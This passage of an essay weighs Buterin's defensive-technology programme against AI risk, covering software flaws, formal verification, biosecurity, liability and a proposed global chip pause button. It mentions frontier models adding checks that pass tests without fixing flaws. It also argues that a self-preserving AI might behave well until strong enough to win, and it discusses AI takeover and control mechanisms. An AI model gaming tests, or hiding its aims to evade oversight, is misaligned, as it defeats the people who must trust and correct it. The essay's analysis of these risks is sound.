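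In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence on a list of technologies to speed up, because it might protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of his 2014 book about superintelligence, reports that he came to think the risk of waiting was low compared with the risk from AI itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that developing AI before other dangerous technologies leaves less time to make the AI safe. A funder who followed the 2002 list could have spent the next twelve years speeding up the technology that Bostrom considered the greater danger by 2014.

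Sandberg replies that prediction is unreliable but not hopeless. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Nielsen suggests having independent people judge each project repeatedly, and studying which past technologies surprised everyone. Both are sensible, but they would help most with technologies that already exist in some form.

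Disagreement among funders can be useful too. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 20% chance of backing a project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will back it. This helps a neglected defence, which needs only one supporter, but it helps a dangerous project in the same way.

Protective and dangerous research may also be hard to separate. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that helpful and dangerous techniques are too entangled for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen, 2024). If work on the defence in the example also brought the attack forward by two years, the defence would arrive in year 6 and the attack in year 3, and the risk would still be 5.9%. But von Neumann went too far, because some protective research, such as work on better air filters, doesn't teach anyone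 how to make a virus.

Sometimes there may be no adequate defence to build first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defensive technology because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, which is much the same reason Wei Dai gives. Some of the recipes for ruin that Nielsen fears might have no defence at all.

Finally, a defence is no use until people have it. If scientists finish it in year 6 but most hospitals don't get it until year 8, the gap is still three years. Nielsen thinks markets deal well with dangers that customers notice at once. Several de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in the 1950s, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people, as with CFCs.

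Nielsen's suggested remedies include a tax on risky products to pay for an investment fund for protective ones. Another is a fundraising contract that refunds donors with a bonus if too few people contribute, so nobody loses by offering to help. Neither would be enough for a defence that every country had to adopt, which would probably need something closer to the Montreal Protocol.

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if some people get around it, just as locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition can also hold a technology back without a ban, as he thinks it did with some kinds of nuclear reactor. And a ban gives people outside the industry a way to reject a technology, which partly addresses Nielsen's worry about the power of those who build it.

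Sandberg argues, mostly on practical grounds, that speeding up a defence is usually easier than stopping a weapon, because researchers resist losing their funding but are happy to accept money for something new. He accepts that this advantage disappears when the money for the defence has to come from somebody else's budget.

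## Is defensive technology keeping up with AI?

AI makes it harder to build defences first, because the same model can often help both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides of a conflict invest more, the extra effort tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

### When both sides improve

A wall along half of a country's border is nearly useless until the country builds the other half, because an invader can walk round the end. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both France and Germany had had twice the resources.

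They apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defenders find *D*. The attacker can expect to have *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defenders missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again. Better search tools therefore help the attacker until both sides can find half the flaws, after which they help the defenders.

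This simple model assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently and that programmers add no new ones. Defenders benefit if similar AI tools tend to find the same flaws. But people also use AI to write a great deal of new code, which has new flaws.

A bigger problem is that the model counts a flaw as harmless once a defender has found it, when in practice somebody still has to repair it. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws an attacker could still use if defenders repaired only some of those they found.

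| Flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair half | Defenders repair a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 73.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 80 |

If defenders repair less than half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping the attacker, and defenders never gain the advantage. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats finding and repairing flaws as separate investments. In its model, attackers give up when defenders' discovery rate multiplied by their repair rate reaches a threshold. Finding flaws ten times as fast therefore brings defenders no closer to that threshold if repairs become ten times slower.

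*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. A hospital that never updates its software gets less safe each time attackers' tools improve, even if Google protects itself well.

Some people doubt that AI will change the balance between offense and defense much. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that new technologies seldom do. The evidence includes death rates in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. This objection is good because nuclear weapons made attack far more destructive, but fear of them may have prevented wars.

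The term "offence-defence balance" is also ambiguous, since people use it for the cost of attacking, the damage attacks do and the temptation to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side is ahead isn't very useful, because the goal is to push the balance towards defence either way.

### A hundred thousand flaws

A publicly disclosed software flaw usually gets an identifier called a CVE. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's total had reached six figures. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

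Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in CVEs (publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities) to people using AI to search for flaws. But according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the number has also grown because more organisations are now allowed to issue CVEs.

A high count of recorded flaws is not bad news in itself, because the flaws existed before anyone recorded them. VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, a share that has stayed steady. In July, when the share for flaws found by AI was about 1%, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

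But if the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. If the 1.4% applied to both years, that number would have risen from about 670 to 1,400. Even this is a rough estimate. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, largely because letting more organisations issue CVEs raised the number of published flaws but not the number that catalogues list as exploited. By the end of September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

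Attackers can also move quickly. VulnCheck runs decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free program that medical practices use to keep patients' records. Five flaws in the program received identifiers on 8 November, and attackers were exploiting them on the decoys within 24 hours (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). A clinic that updates its software once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

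### Why finding a flaw is not fixing it

So far, AI has sped up the search for software flaws much more than the work of getting them fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. After someone reports a flaw, the program's maintainers have to confirm that it is real, find its cause, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version. Everyone who uses the program then has to install that version.

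In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in important software. This was an attempt at differential technological development, since defenders got the tool before most attackers could have anything like it. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By October it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had been able to check only about 6,000.

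VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. In about two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, far below the half that defenders would need in the example above.

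The true rate is probably higher. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, and maintainers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Project Glasswing may be working much better for large companies than for volunteers, but outsiders can measure only its results for volunteers.

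Some reports also waste maintainers' time. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans on request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by early November. They had confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Maintainers could ask AI to write the repairs too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models seldom succeeded. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. We can't judge from six hard cases how well models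 repair ordinary flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But the results are a good reason for someone who knows the program to read each repair before it's released.

Even releasing a fix can help attackers, because they can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

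By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. This was a narrow success for defenders. People who wanted to fix the flaws had used AI to find them, but millions of website owners then had to install the fix before attackers could exploit the flaws it revealed.

### Proving that a program is safe

If maintainers could prove that a program had no dangerous flaws, they wouldn't have to race attackers to find them. In May 2026 Buterin responded to the claim that AI will make secure code impossible by saying he was much more optimistic, largely because AI can also help with formal verification. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes the design he has in mind, in which engineers prove the most important part of a system correct and isolate the less important parts so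 that a failure there can't spread.

Testing checks whether a program works on particular inputs, while formal verification mathematically proves that it has a stated property for every possible input. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this work suits AI unusually well because a small program can check each proof. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

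Proofs used to take experts years, so hardly anyone produced them for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up, sped up the work. They began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude then proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points, or places where a test feeds in data, in 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

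The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but software checks them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them.

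These results are impressive, but EconoTimes notes that the proofs do not rule out other kinds of bug. A program that never crashes can still show your medical records to the wrong person. The proofs also apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, while most servers use a more complicated type called x86. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers everything one x86 program does. Leip's team hopes to turn the method into a routine that others can reuse.

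Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties someone has proved. A proof is only as good as the statement it proves and the model of the machine it relies on, and people still have to check both. Keles points out that even well-known verified systems turned out to have bugs after experts had examined them for years. AI now produces proofs far faster than experts can examine the assumptions behind them. For some software, such as user interfaces, it is hard even to define correctness.

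Formal verification is therefore a real defence, but few people benefit from it yet. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines and planning from the beginning for people to adopt the verified code. That is sensible, since a proof protects only those who run the version it covers. If Claude repairs a library so that a proof will succeed, the maintainers still have to accept the repair and users have to install it.

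### When the cipher is the weak point

Formal verification can show that a program implements a cipher exactly as specified, but it can't help if the cipher's mathematics is weak. Most modern cryptography relies on problems that experts believe are hard but have never proved to be.

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

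Buterin has a lot at stake here, because Ethereum and the zero-knowledge proofs he recommends both depend on cryptography. Replacing a cipher takes much longer than updating one program, since banks, browsers, phones and governments all have to switch. The United States published standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024, after eight years of work, and plans to retire the older methods by 2035.

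Keeping an attack secret can give defenders time to make such a change, but only until somebody else discovers it. In December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her position seems right for weaknesses that people can repair. Researchers can work on replacements in the open while keeping the details of an attack private, so work on defenses is easier to separate from work on attacks here than in many other fields.

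### Defences against disease

Defenders have less time and fewer second chances in biology than in software, because a weakness in the human body can't be fixed with a software update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A single study is weak support for such a broad claim, but the defensive tools Buterin hopes for are still some way from general use. Four of them are assessed in the table.

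| Tool | Does it exist? | Does it work? | Do people use it widely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-UVC lamps | Yes, on sale | Very well against airborne germs in experiments, but few trials measure illness | No |
| Air filters | Yes, and cheap | They reliably remove particles, but evidence on illness is mixed | In hospitals and aircraft, but less in schools and offices |
| Wastewater monitoring | Yes | Well for germs that laboratories look for | Common in rich countries for known germs, rare for unknown ones |
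| Screening of DNA orders | Yes | Well for known threats, if someone keeps the software up to date | By most large suppliers, but not all |

Far-UVC lamps emit ultraviolet light that damages germs but barely penetrates human skin. Researchers at Columbia University reported in 2024 that the lamps removed more than 99% of an airborne virus in a room where people were working. But people also catch diseases in rooms without lamps. A trial of a related kind of ultraviolet device in four Australian nursing homes, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025, found no clear effect on its main measure, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer respiratory infections. Halving the spread of a disease with clean air, as in Buterin's example, would require lamps or filters in far more places.

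Wastewater monitoring has already prompted action. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage, and the health service offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine. London had no paralytic cases. But the scientists were testing for a known virus. To detect an unknown germ, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and pick out what is unusual, which costs more and takes more skill.

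Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous germ or toxin. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that the checking software missed many of them. They told the software's makers about the problem before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

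This is a good example of defenders using a head start, and the fix took months. But the software works only if suppliers use it, and at the end of 2025 few countries required suppliers to screen their orders. A customer with bad intentions needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen. Governments could close much of this gap by passing a law, without new technology.

### Correcting falsehoods

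Community Notes, which Buterin admires, has better evidence for it than most defences. In a 2025 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Slaughter and colleagues tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a note with a blend of similar posts that didn't. Once a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46% less and liked it about 44% less than they otherwise would have.

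Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12%. Since notes cut later reposts by 46%, roughly three-quarters of reposts must have happened before the note appeared. An earlier study by Chuai and colleagues found no clear sign that introducing Community Notes had reduced engagement with misleading posts in general. The two studies are compatible because notes reduce reposts of the posts that get them, but most misleading posts get none or get one too late.

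The delay is partly due to the design, which requires people who usually disagree to find the same note helpful. Fewer than one in ten proposed notes reach the public. AI might speed up the process, and in 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes while people still decided which ones to show. But AI can also produce falsehoods faster, and raters have limited attention, so they could end up in the same position as the open-source maintainers.

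Community Notes is at least widely available, and Meta replaced its US fact-checking programme with a similar system in 2025. Neither system can counter private scams, such as phone calls in a cloned voice, because there is no crowd to review them.

### Who pays for defence?

There is no reliable figure for total spending on the technologies Buterin wants, partly because nobody agrees on which ones count. Cyber defence is not short of money overall. The research firm Gartner expected organisations to spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together invested about $400 billion that year, much of it in data centres for AI.

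Most security spending protects the organisation that pays for it, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software protect everyone who uses it and often earn nothing. Paying them to check reports of flaws and release fixes would probably do more good now than paying for another tool to find flaws, since they already have more reports than they can handle.

Defence against disease has a similar problem but no industry of comparable size to support it. Buterin estimates that several neglected defences would need at most $5 billion. This is a guess, but the amount is less than those four companies invested every five days in 2025.

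## Can building reduce the risk from superintelligence itself?

Clean air and safer software mainly protect people from what other people might do with AI. Buterin admits in *My techno-optimism* that these defenses don't solve the problem of superintelligence, which he calls "the big elephant in the room". An AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. He thinks an AI far more intelligent than us might leave no survivors if it turned against us.

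He also writes that "someone is going to create a superintelligent AI eventually" unless a world government is powerful enough to catch every small group with a few computers.

### Solar panels and superintelligence

This is surprising from someone who denies that the progress of solar power was preordained. If deliberate effort can change the course of one technology, it seems strange that it couldn't keep another from being developed.

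Buterin's two claims are compatible. His claim about solar panels concerns when and why they became cheap, while the one about superintelligence concerns only whether it comes, with no deadline. He can think that somebody will build it eventually and that people can still affect when that happens, what they build first, what form the AI takes and who controls it.

But the history of solar power is weaker evidence that builders can steer AI than it seems. Panels could become cheap once enough people bought them, even though most of the world bought none, whereas preventing superintelligence would require everyone to hold back from building it. If 1,000 small groups each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of building it, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded in the first year, and success within ten years would be almost certain.

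This reasoning holds only if small groups can afford to try to build superintelligence, and at present they can't. As long as only a few companies have enough computing power, governments could monitor all of them without monitoring everyone else. Buterin's "eventually" therefore allows for a period, perhaps a long one, when ordinary governments could prevent superintelligence if they agreed to.

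### One project for the whole world

Many people who fear superintelligence want a single international body to build it. One proposed body is a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Another proposal is a "pivotal act", in which people use a powerful AI once to make the world much easier to defend, and then remain in charge.

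Buterin's practical objection is that people don't seem to trust any particular body with so much power. In all nine polls he ran across three platforms, respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, by at least two to one in seven of them.

If each poll were a coin toss, delay would win all nine only once in 512 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But the respondents were mostly Buterin's followers, and he notes that each poll was small. Anyone who wanted neither a monopoly nor a delay had to pick one or abstain. Respondents also weren't told who would enforce a worldwide delay, which might take a body as powerful as the monopolist they had rejected.

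The polls led Buterin to wonder whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licences for a few companies. He suggested pairing it with a rule that all permitted models be open source, which would reduce the profit in building them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to a Senate press release linked in *The accountability substitution* (Grossman, 2026). Grossman, who doubts the danger, describes that September as a time of "AI panic".

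Buterin still distrusts plans that depend on one trusted group. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), he objected to a proposal that safety-minded companies get as far ahead of everyone else as possible.

### A balance among many AIs

Buterin calls the opposite approach "polytheistic AI", in which many people and companies develop AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. He has tried to maintain a similar balance in Ethereum, where deliberate effort cut Prysm's share of the network from above 70% to under 45%.

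Ethereum treats a transaction as final once computers with two-thirds of the votes agree on it, so when Prysm had more than 70%, a bug in that one program could have made a false record final. At 45%, such a bug couldn't do that, but a bad enough one could still stop the network from finalising anything.

But Ethereum was an easier case than AI. The rival programs all do the same job, so people who gave up Prysm lost little and could switch back. A company that gave up the most capable AI for the sake of balance could lose most of its customers.

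He thinks a balance among superintelligent AIs would be unstable because they could improve themselves. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if their growth rate rises as they become more capable, a small lead gets bigger.

Suppose laboratory A's AI has a capability of 1.1 and laboratory B's has 1. With steady growth, both improve by about 10% a month. With accelerating growth, each AI's monthly growth rate is proportional to its own capability, so B's starts at 10% and A's at 11%. An AI that starts at *c* reaches *c*/(1 − *ct*/10) after *t* months.

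| Months | Steady growth: A and B | A divided by B | Accelerating growth: A and B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 and 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 and 2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 and 2.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 and 5 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.7 and 2.5 | 1.1 | 110 and 10 | 11 |

In both versions, B is always about four weeks behind A. That lag never matters much if growth is steady, but if growth accelerates, A eventually has an AI 11 times as capable as B's and could use the four weeks to make sure that B never catches up.

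Under the accelerating formula, capability soon becomes infinite, so a shortage of chips or electricity would have to slow growth before then. Nobody knows whether growth would slow before a lead became decisive. In Buterin's worst case, one AI is the first to make a sudden leap, such as finding a new algorithm, which lets it discover all the other improvements before its rivals do.

Leading laboratories have stayed fairly close together so far, but the best open-weight models lag by more than the four weeks in this example. Ethereum's members could also correct an imbalance when they noticed one, whereas Buterin fears that nobody will be able to do so once AIs are more powerful than people.

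### Joining minds to machines

Even if the balance held, Buterin wouldn't like the result. When he asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in those novels live comfortably for about 400 years, but AIs called Minds are completely in charge, and Buterin compares the humans to pets. He doubts that people could control a superintelligence the way crews in *Star Trek* control their ships' computers. He likens it to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and suspects that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

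Buterin adds that civilisations in which humans ceded control would outperform those in which they insisted on it. Barnett and colleagues use almost the same argument to predict that AI agents will replace AI tools. Buterin therefore accepts much of the determinists' reasoning about how competition shapes the form AI takes, and he looks for a form that could survive that competition.

Buterin proposes joining people to the machines. This would start with tools that keep a person involved, such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and could cut the time for exchanging information with a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers. Buterin would like an open-source movement focused on security to lead this work, because an interface that reads from and writes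 to people's minds would give its owner alarming power.

Competition is a problem for this plan too, since a machine without a human partner might still be faster. Buterin imagines a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than we do. At that speed, it would take one second to solve a problem that takes a person 1,000 seconds. If the two work together and the person still does 1% of the thinking, the person's share takes ten seconds and the whole problem takes about 11. The pair is about 91 times as fast as the person alone, but the machine would be about 11 times faster without the person.

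A better interface would speed up only communication. If the partners also had to exchange ten messages at two seconds each, they would need 31 seconds. Cutting each message to milliseconds would bring this back to about 11 seconds, but no lower, because the person would think no faster. Even if the person did only 0.1% of the thinking, the machine alone would still be twice as fast as the pair.

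Uploading might remove this limit, since an uploaded mind could run on faster hardware, but there may not be time to develop it. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* objects that AGI is likely to arrive far sooner than powerful brain-computer interfaces. In trials so far, people with implants have mostly used them to move a cursor or to speak through a computer, which is far simpler than sharing thoughts with an AI.

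Merging could still work if speed weren't the only thing that mattered. People might value human judgement about what an AI should aim for, and the law could require a person to approve important decisions. Buterin also makes a reasonable case that human feedback at each step would make an AI less likely to do something nobody wanted. He thinks another advantage of the plan is that it gives developers an alternative to stopping.

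But a law that required human involvement would have to restrain anyone trying to build a faster AI without it. Merging therefore can't replace restraint, because it needs limits on independent AI at least until the merged version can compete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the alternatives to letting AIs take charge are all either worse or severely unstable. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

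### When the first failure is final

The main criticism of Buterin's optimism is that his examples all gave people time to correct their mistakes. He writes that one version of a technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it, as long as people make the effort. Governments acted against CFCs and London's smog only after the damage had begun. If the first failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to build the next version.

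Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that engineers learn how to prevent further ones as soon as the first has happened. Over ten generations, the chance of a catastrophe is about 40%. What engineers learn from it can make people safer only if people survive it, and even then they will have suffered terrible harm once.

The past successes Buterin cites are good evidence that people can respond to visible harm, but not much evidence about whether they can prevent a harm they have never seen. He partly recognizes this, since he says AI may be unlike earlier technologies because it could leave no survivors.

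One reply is that smaller accidents will come first. Mathias Biilmann, of the software company Netlify, thinks it unlikely that we will go straight from "all is good" to extermination (*Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann, 2026). OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give this some support, because they followed accidents that killed nobody.

Such warnings weaken the criticism but don't remove it. An AI that wanted to protect itself, and understood that it was too weak to win, would have a good reason to behave well until it was stronger. Fixes for earlier accidents might then not prevent the most serious one. And if AI were improving very quickly, the last warning might come only a few weeks before the disaster.

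### Making somebody pay

By January 2025, Buterin considered the shortage of time the strongest objection to his programme. He responded in "d/acc: one year later", which ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025). Critics had told him that AGI might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. He conceded that in 2023 his only strategy for slowing dangerous work had been a vague appeal not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

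Buterin remained wary of detailed rules because they go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a strong model, V3, for only $6 million. That comparison is a little unfair, because DeepSeek's figure covers the final training run and excludes earlier research. But he was right that a limit based on training costs can soon miss the models it was meant to cover. He also thought armed forces were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

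His first proposal was liability, so that people harmed by AI could sue. He considered holding users liable, as well as the developers who build a model and the deployers who offer it as a service. Suing users would encourage people to choose AI that does what they intend, but many users couldn't pay for the damage from a disaster. Deployers and developers usually have more money and a lot of influence over how safe a model is.

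Buterin also suggested making owners liable for equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would be hard on a hospital that was itself a victim of the attack. But it would give every organisation a reason to install security updates, which is where defence against software flaws is weakest.

Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the catastrophe killed everyone, liability couldn't be enforced at all.

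Biilmann expects liability to create a natural pace for AI development. It probably would for products that leak data or break into other companies' computers, and these may be the accidents people learn from. Buterin needed something other than liability to address failures that can't be recovered from.

### A switch for the world's AI chips

Buterin wrote that if he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want a way to slow AI everywhere at once. This would mean being able to cut the world's available computing power by "~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period", as quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*.

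In the most advanced version, every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only with three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one country's chips running while switching off another's. Laptops and other consumer machines would be exempt, and would presumably account for much of the remaining 1% to 10%.

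Buterin repeated the figures in December 2025, after Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. He said that preparing such a button would be better than slowing down immediately, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that a year later he suggested another physical check, splitting a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation would hold all of them.

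Unlike a halt to construction, a switch inside the chip would still apply if companies moved their data centres to a friendlier country, because the chip would need its weekly signatures anywhere. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, but Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* points out that building in the region continued, and that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

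But the switch would have to be in place long before anyone needed it, because chips already in use don't have it. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip contained the switch, those chips would provide 90% of the total after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6. Retiring old chips would shorten the wait, though it would be longer if any manufacturer refused to take part. If superintelligence could arrive within five years, as Buterin thinks possible, the 99% cut might not be available in time.

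Requiring all three signatures also makes a pause easy to start. Suppose each body has an 80% chance of refusing to sign in a real emergency and a 1% chance of refusing by mistake in any year. At least one would refuse in 99.2% of emergencies, but the chance of a false alarm would be about 3% each year. If stopping the chips took two refusals, false alarms would almost disappear, but the bodies would miss about one emergency in ten.

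A single body could also threaten to refuse in order to get something it wanted. Buterin doesn't name the three bodies, and choosing them may be harder than designing the chip. Freese (2026) argues in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that a pause button is primarily a matter of political authority, and that somebody outside the race must have the legitimate power to press it. Buterin's design at least takes the decision away from the companies, whereas OpenAI itself decided on its pauses in 2026. But the polls suggested that Buterin's followers didn't trust a multinational body to build advanced AI, and they might not trust three such bodies to switch it off.

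Pressing the button would also be very expensive. Companies would have to stop or ration services that people use every day, including the AI that finds and repairs software flaws, so a pause would also slow some defensive work. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicts that a pause would frighten investors and probably turn into an AI winter, a long period with little funding for AI. That prediction may be too confident, but the more expensive a pause would be, the longer officials would hesitate when the evidence of danger was unclear.

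Whether the sacrifice would be worthwhile depends on what people did with the time. Buterin claims that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The covid vaccines suggest a smaller gain. Scientists developed the first ones in under a year. Vaccines had typically taken about ten years, and the previous record was about four. On that evidence, two years of emergency work might do what would normally take eight to twenty. This would still be very valuable if researchers knew what to work on and had enough computing power.

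### Is building enough?

With his additions, Buterin largely concedes that building defences isn't enough if superintelligence is close. He still prefers liability and would turn to the pause only if convinced that stronger measures were necessary.

Buterin doesn't think restraint is enough either. He calls both measures temporary, because whatever a supercomputer can do now, a laptop will probably be able to do five years later. Five years looks too short based on hardware alone. The supercomputer ASCI Red first performed a trillion calculations a second in 1996, and good laptops took about 15 years to match it. Better algorithms could shorten the gap for AI. But with 15 years rather than five, governments could watch a limited number of data centres for long enough to build many of the defences he wants.

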